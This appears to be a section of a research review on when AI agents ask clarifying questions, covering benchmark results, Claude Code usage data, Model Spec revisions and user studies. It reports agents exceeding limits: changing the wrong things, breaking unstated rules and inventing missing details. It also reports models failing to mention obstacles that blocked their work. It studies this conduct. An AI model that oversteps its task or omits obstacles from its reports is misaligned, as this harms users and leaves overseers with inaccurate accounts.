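These averages combine very different results from individual models. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of runs, and its score rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent of runs, and its score stayed at 79 per cent. Asking helped much more when the missing information was outcome-critical. On such tasks in MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 14 to 70 per cent.

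On MCP-Atlas, letting the five models ask questions raised their scores by 29 to 45 points when a constraint was missing and by 23 to 33 points when part of the goal was missing, so agents can evidently notice these missing constraints. The comparison with AM-Bench isn't exact, because many of these tasks lacked two pieces of information and the gains also depend on how well agents used the answers. But the results fit the idea that agents are more likely to notice a gap that interferes with the task. Pu and colleagues' filter also removed many of the gaps that would be hardest to notice, because a request often still makes sense without one of its restrictions.

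The two benchmarks gave opposite results on whether agents do worse with vague information or with missing information. In AM-Bench, success was lower when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, for all three kinds of information. In a test on TheAgentCompany, Pu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6 per cent of tasks after they deleted information and 19.2 per cent after they replaced it with phrases such as "the file". They suggest that vague words lead agents to make confident guesses, whereas agents may notice when information is missing. This is consistent with AM-Bench's results for goals and context, where agents asked more often about missing information than about ambiguous information. The AM-Bench tasks with missing information also remove more of the surrounding clues than the ambiguous ones do, which may explain why success was lower.

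### Vague targets and impossible requests

A vague target makes a harder test, because an agent can pick any object that fits the description and carry on. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They varied how clearly the request stated the action, how exactly it identified the target, and how far a mistake could spread. This gave 32 versions of each job (4 × 4 × 2), or 2,208 requests in all. A program compared the system before and after each run to see what the agent had changed.

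Agents asked steadily more often as the target became vaguer, although a vague target doesn't prevent them from continuing. Ji and colleagues explain that the agent can see the candidates and so has a concrete question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means. A vague statement of the action gives the agent less to ask about. As that statement became vaguer over four levels, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness asked in 30.2, 33.9, 63.1 and then 49.6 per cent of runs. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could damage a shared or live system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent).

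Agents seem to ask when missing information stops them or leaves them with a visible choice, and an unstated prohibition usually does neither. Even when the choice is visible, agents often don't ask. DeepSeek V4 in the OpenCode harness acted in 82.9 per cent of runs when the target was exact and in 81.3 per cent when it was vaguest. Among all runs in which agents acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9 per cent with an exact target to 8.6 per cent with the vaguest. Depending on the model and harness, between 55.8 and 67.8 per cent of the runs with an action changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary.

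*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests gaps that produce an error message. Its 516 tasks take place in nine simulated apps, including ones for shopping, email and music. Some requests are underspecified, as when the user wants to return "the shirt" but has bought several. Others are impossible, as when the user gives an email address that doesn't exist and the app won't send the message. In a third group, the agent has to get approval before it acts, sometimes because the user has asked for this, for instance by telling it to check first if a price has gone up. All three kinds of task come from the same 34 scenarios, so the underlying work is similar.

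| Model | Underspecified | Impossible | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.0% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.3% | 55.9% | 67.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 36.3% | 51.0% | 66.7% |

The table shows how often agents completed the task and asked everything they needed to. All three models did worst on the underspecified requests, where the agent gets no error message and no condition requires it to stop.

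Claude Opus 4.7 did best across all 516 tasks, including harder ones that combine several problems, completing 48.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1 per cent when Chen and colleagues put the user's answers in the prompt, and 12.8 per cent when the user refused to answer anything. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in getting the information. Some agents never detected the problem, some detected it but invented the missing detail, and others asked a good question but dropped an earlier requirement while following the answer.

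### When the answer comes too late

An agent that asks a good question halfway through a task may already have built the wrong thing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this delay in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They took 84 of Pu and colleagues' altered tasks, turned off the agents' ability to ask, and inserted a message from the user with the missing information, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps the agent normally needed for the complete task.

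Their model of the delay is simple:

value of the answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − committed share)

The *committed share* is the fraction of the agent's steps so far that depended on the missing information. The model assumes that the agent can't undo these steps. If an answer would have added 40 points at the start and the committed share is now three-quarters, the answer can add at most 10. A goal affects nearly everything an agent does, so Gulati and colleagues expected the value of an answer about the goal to fall quickly. The location of a data file affects only some steps, and the agent may find the file on its own.

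The table shows how often agents solved a task at least once in three tries.

| Benchmark and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, data source | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
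| SWE-Bench Pro, data source | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, the answer about the goal lost most of its value between 10 and 30 per cent of the way through the task. The answer about the data source was less useful at the start, but its value declined more gradually. The abstract says that an answer after the midpoint is worse than never asking, but the SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this. On that benchmark, an answer at 90 per cent was still better than no answer for every kind of information in the table, perhaps because an agent can keep editing its code until it submits it.

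Each row is based on only 18 to 31 task-model pairs, and some scores exceed those for the complete request, so small differences mean little. On TheAgentCompany, agents solved too few tasks, even with full information, to show a clear effect of timing. The safest conclusion is that early answers help more, though how much more depends on the task.

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models choose when to ask, in 100 sessions each on tasks from TheAgentCompany. The prompt warned that the task "may be missing critical information" and told the models to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 per cent of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50 per cent for Claude, which would be late for a question about the goal if the MCP-Atlas pattern holds elsewhere. GPT-5.2 asked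 more often than Claude but succeeded in 3 per cent of sessions, compared with Claude's 11 per cent.

### The same model in a different harness

Pu and colleagues had tested the same three models on TheAgentCompany, where the models asked in 87, 79 and 32 per cent of runs. The two studies differed in their choice of tasks and in their instructions, so neither set of figures shows how often the models ask in general.

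AM-Bench holds the tasks constant and varies the harness. The table shows how often each pairing asked, averaged over the six altered versions.

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
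| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 13.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Average | 10.7% | 9.5% | 26.6% | 8.5% | |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked almost 16 times as often in NullClaw as in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked roughly half as often in NullClaw. Most of the difference between harnesses comes from NullClaw, since the other three averages are within about two points of one another. NullClaw's observed success on the altered tasks was 19.9 per cent, slightly below Codex's 22.2, but the estimate with answers put NullClaw ahead, at 36.0 per cent to Codex's 29.6.

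Ji and colleagues found a similar effect with Codex-5.1-mini, which asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in the Codex harness but in only 10.5 per cent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after presenting a plan or a trial run. They suspect that the Codex harness makes asking an obvious option by providing a tool for it, but they didn't test this by adding such a tool to OpenCode.

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3. The models that did best on complete tasks didn't do best on incomplete ones. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates on complete tasks, about 84 and 82 per cent, but came fourth and fifth on the altered ones, with 17.0 and 13.6. GLM-5.3 did better than both on the altered tasks, with 23.7, though it completed only about 69 per cent of the complete ones. Developers have released stronger models since, so the exact rates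 may already be out of date.

### Questions nobody needed

A benchmark can measure needless questions only if some of its tasks require no questions, as with the complete versions of AM-Bench's tasks. On those, agents in NullClaw asked questions 6.3 percentage points more often than agents in the other harnesses. On the altered tasks, the difference was 17.0 points. Some of NullClaw's extra questions were therefore needless, but most of the difference appeared where information was missing. GLM-5.3 in Codex left a complete task unfinished to ask a question in only one of 141 runs.

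Pu and colleagues' benign gaps are a subtler case, because information is missing but agents can usually work it out. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 74 per cent of runs with an outcome-critical gap, but it also asked in 58 per cent of runs with a benign one, where it could usually have managed without interrupting the user.

Instructions can make an agent ask fewer questions, but it may then make less progress. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting there waiting to help, it asked 266 questions across 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, and being able to ask raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The additional 142 questions added 8.9 points, about half as much per question as the other 124. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends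 on the value of the user's time, which the study didn't measure.

AppWorld-UL can't show how often agents ask needlessly about complete requests, because every task requires at least one question. It does record which questions were necessary. In tasks that agents completed, 80 to 91 per cent of their questions were necessary, compared with 40 to 47 per cent in tasks they failed. Chen and colleagues leave needless questions out of the main score to avoid penalising reasonable ones that they hadn't anticipated.

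Pu and colleagues describe ClarifyBench (2026) as simulating users whose requests may be explicit, ambiguous or impossible. Like Matsnev's tests, it could therefore show both when an agent asks needless questions and when it fails to ask necessary ones.

### Hidden rules and helpful users

No agent could have inferred some of the rules missing from AM-Bench's tasks, so the zero success rate for missing constraints is less alarming than it looks. In the meeting-scheduling task, the version without the ban on protected profiles and validation files also lacks the warnings in the tool descriptions. It tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opened those files was following its instructions.

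The ambiguous version is a fairer test of whether agents notice doubtful permissions, because it gives them a conflict to ask about. It forbids clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions present the same files as part of the final submission. Across all tasks with an ambiguous constraint, agents asked in only 5.8 per cent of runs and broke the intended rules in more than half. This is better evidence that agents overlook doubtful permissions, though it still depends on the researchers' view of what a careful agent should have questioned.

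As in earlier experiments, the simulated users are unusually helpful. Those in *LHAW* and AppWorld-UL reply at once, and Chen and colleagues found only four wrong replies among the 312 they read from AppWorld-UL. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), which tests conversations rather than agents that act, uses less cooperative simulated users, with six personalities and noisy behaviour. It found that ten language models consistently asked too little.

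## Records of when deployed assistants ask

People who use a coding agent at work can ignore its questions, interrupt it or take over the job, unlike the helpful simulated users in most benchmarks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures from real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

### When Claude Code stops

Anthropic divides each session into turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The researchers could not read the sessions for privacy reasons, so they had Claude rate how complex each task was and identify why work had stopped.

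In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, but Claude's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can partly judge its own uncertainty. Anthropic adds that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect the figures.

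Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, but it may not catch a larger share of the gaps in them, because complex requests probably leave more out. Suppose that 10 per cent of simple tasks and 40 per cent of complex tasks have a gap, and that Claude asks on 5 per cent of simple tasks and 10 per cent of complex ones. Even if every question is about a real gap, Claude misses half the gaps in simple tasks and three-quarters of those in complex ones. Anthropic's data cannot rule this out, because nobody counted the gaps.

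The most common reasons for Claude's stops were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13 per cent of the stops were explicitly about an unclear request, though some of the choices between approaches probably also depended on a preference the user hadn't stated. In most of the others, Claude either had a visible choice to offer or needed something from the user to continue, much like the agents that asked in the benchmarks.

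Users' reasons for interrupting Claude show some of what it failed to ask about. In 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. New users interrupted about 5 per cent of turns and more experienced users about 9 per cent. If the 32 per cent applies equally to both groups, users interrupted for this reason in roughly 1.6 to 2.9 per cent of turns. This range includes corrections of ordinary mistakes and leaves out anything users pointed out after the turn ended or never noticed, so it can't be read as an estimate of the gaps Claude missed. In another 5 per cent of interruptions, users changed the requirements partway through. Some of them may not have known what they wanted until they saw the work under way.

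### Obstacles the model doesn't mention

An agent can also run into a problem and say nothing about it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two of the company's own tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as the earlier model on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. These results come from developer testing, not records of use, but the new models are available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and OpenAI's API.

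A user who doesn't know that a file is missing can't supply it, and may think the work is complete. The agent could have asked for the file, or said that it had continued without it.

OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, so the models could report many of the obstacles when prompted to. This fits the benchmark finding that the same model asks at very different rates in different harnesses. Companies that build their own products on these models may therefore have to write similar instructions.

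### What developers want their models to do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises an early version that told models to state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. This was a guideline, the weakest type of rule in the document, and context alone could override it.

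In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tied asking to how much harm a mistake would do. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. By this standard, it should ask before deleting anything, though it needn't ask how to order the icons.

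According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company expects agents to fill in unstated details on their own instead of asking about each one, while carefully controlling the side effects of their actions. They should minimise irreversible actions, act in proportion to the goal and avoid unpleasant surprises, and weigh all this against finishing the job quickly and well. In terms of the earlier restaurant calculation, choosing a reversible action reduces the harm from a wrong guess, so the agent can more often go ahead without asking. For example, an agent that moves the wrong files into a folder does little harm because it can move them back.

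OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. It now rests on five values, one of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found a longer discussion of unclear requests:

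- If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover every reading.
- If the user might not endorse the request on reflection, or might want to take up a new opportunity, the model should check with them.
- Otherwise, it should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

Under the revised text, a model also should not treat its prediction of what someone would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. It can, however, point out that they may later regret sending an angry email. This implies that a model that suspects a missing feature, something the user cares about but hasn't stated, should raise it with the user. In methods such as ALGAE, a language model adds its best guess to the robot's list of features without doing so.

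Another new part covers memory. A model may use earlier conversations to fill in what a request leaves out, but shouldn't generalise too far from them or let them override the details of the request. Memory can save the user from answering the same question twice, but it can also hide a gap in the model's knowledge of what the user wants if their preference has changed since the remembered conversation.

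Users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this, although it may make little practical difference. A criticism that matters more for when to ask is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The phrase "as needed" leaves the model to decide when a question is necessary.

Anthropic says in the Claude Code study that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue.

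These documents describe how developers intend their models to behave. OpenAI wrote in March that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind revisions and can never cover every situation. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the same statement in its report on the October version.

### How people respond to questions

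There is little public evidence about how people react to clarifying questions in everyday use, and some of the largest records come from web search. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) drew on more than 74.6 million occasions when the search engine Bing showed a clarifying question. The question appeared between the search bar and the results, with an average of three answers to click on. Users could scroll past it, and the log wouldn't show whether the question had annoyed them, they had overlooked it or they had already found what they wanted. Users need much more patience with an agent that stops work until they answer.

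*User Engagement Prediction for Clarification in Search* (2021) warns that clarification carries a higher risk of dissatisfying users, even in search. The paper trains a model on Bing's records to predict how much people will engage with a question, given their query and the search results. A search engine could use such predictions to skip questions that most people would ignore. But engagement is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a question about a rare but serious mistake might be worth asking even if it gets few clicks.

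Claude Code's approval requests offer some indirect evidence about how well users tolerate being asked. By default, the tool asks the user to approve every action, so the requests don't show that Claude has noticed anything. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned the requests off completely in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Anthropic attributes the difference to users gradually coming to trust the tool, but they may have grown tired of the requests. The two groups may also differ because people who disliked the tool probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

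Users' irritation at being asked questions is even harder to find in the data. In 17 per cent of interruptions, users stopped Claude because it was slow, hanging or excessive, but that category doesn't separate excessive questions from excessive work.

### How many questions a learner can afford

The length of Claude Code's turns gives a rough idea of when a question saves time. Suppose the user takes 20 seconds to read and answer a question, and a wrong guess wastes one whole turn. For a 45-second turn, asking saves time on average only if the guess would be wrong more than 44 per cent of the time (20/45). By January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and for those turns the threshold is below 1 per cent. This calculation ignores any damage beyond lost time, which would justify more questions, and the delay when the user is away from their desk, which would justify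 fewer.

Short questions can still add up. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. At one 20-second question every ten minutes, a user would spend 40 minutes a week answering 120 questions, and would lose more time if each question also broke their concentration.

Asking questions may have another drawback, which users don't notice. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled online experiment with 180 people, rather than records of everyday use. Each participant made three decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, with the help of an AI assistant. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions. Everyone received one good answer and two that each broke a requirement stated in the instructions.

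People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking its answers, wrote fewer follow-up requests and more often accepted an answer unchanged, including answers with a mistake. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher. Of the 180 participants, 143 said that they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI.

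People were most likely to overlook mistakes closely related to something the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves or have someone do it. If the answer respected this preference but missed the deadline, people were more likely to overlook the mistake than if it was on a topic the assistant hadn't asked about. They may have assumed that because the assistant had asked about installation, it had handled the rest of the installation correctly.

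Zheng and colleagues compared asking questions and then giving a personalised answer with asking no questions, so they can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of seeing one's preferences in the answer. Participants were also deciding about imaginary situations, and might check more carefully with their own money at stake. Still, if the effect holds in real use, a learner that asks about one gap makes its user less likely to catch another, so the benefit of a question would have to outweigh that reduced checking as well as the few seconds it takes to answer.

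### Gaps that leave no record

Usage records count the questions an assistant asked. If the assistant overlooks a gap and the user doesn't notice it either, the session looks the same as one in which nothing was missing. An agent that silently works around a missing file also appears to have completed its turn normally.

Counts of interventions are more informative alongside success rates. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. That drop alone could mean that Claude needed less help or that people had stopped paying attention. Claude's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled over the same period, which makes the first explanation more likely. But Claude also judged whether sessions succeeded, and it could miss the same unstated wish when rating a session as when doing the work.

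Outsiders also depend on what a developer decides to measure and publish. Anthropic chose the product, the period and the categories, and its findings support its own recommendation that developers train models to ask. It acknowledges many of the limits, including that the study covers one company's models and that the sessions come from a tool people use overwhelmingly for software engineering, where they can often test the result. The data end in early 2026, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.
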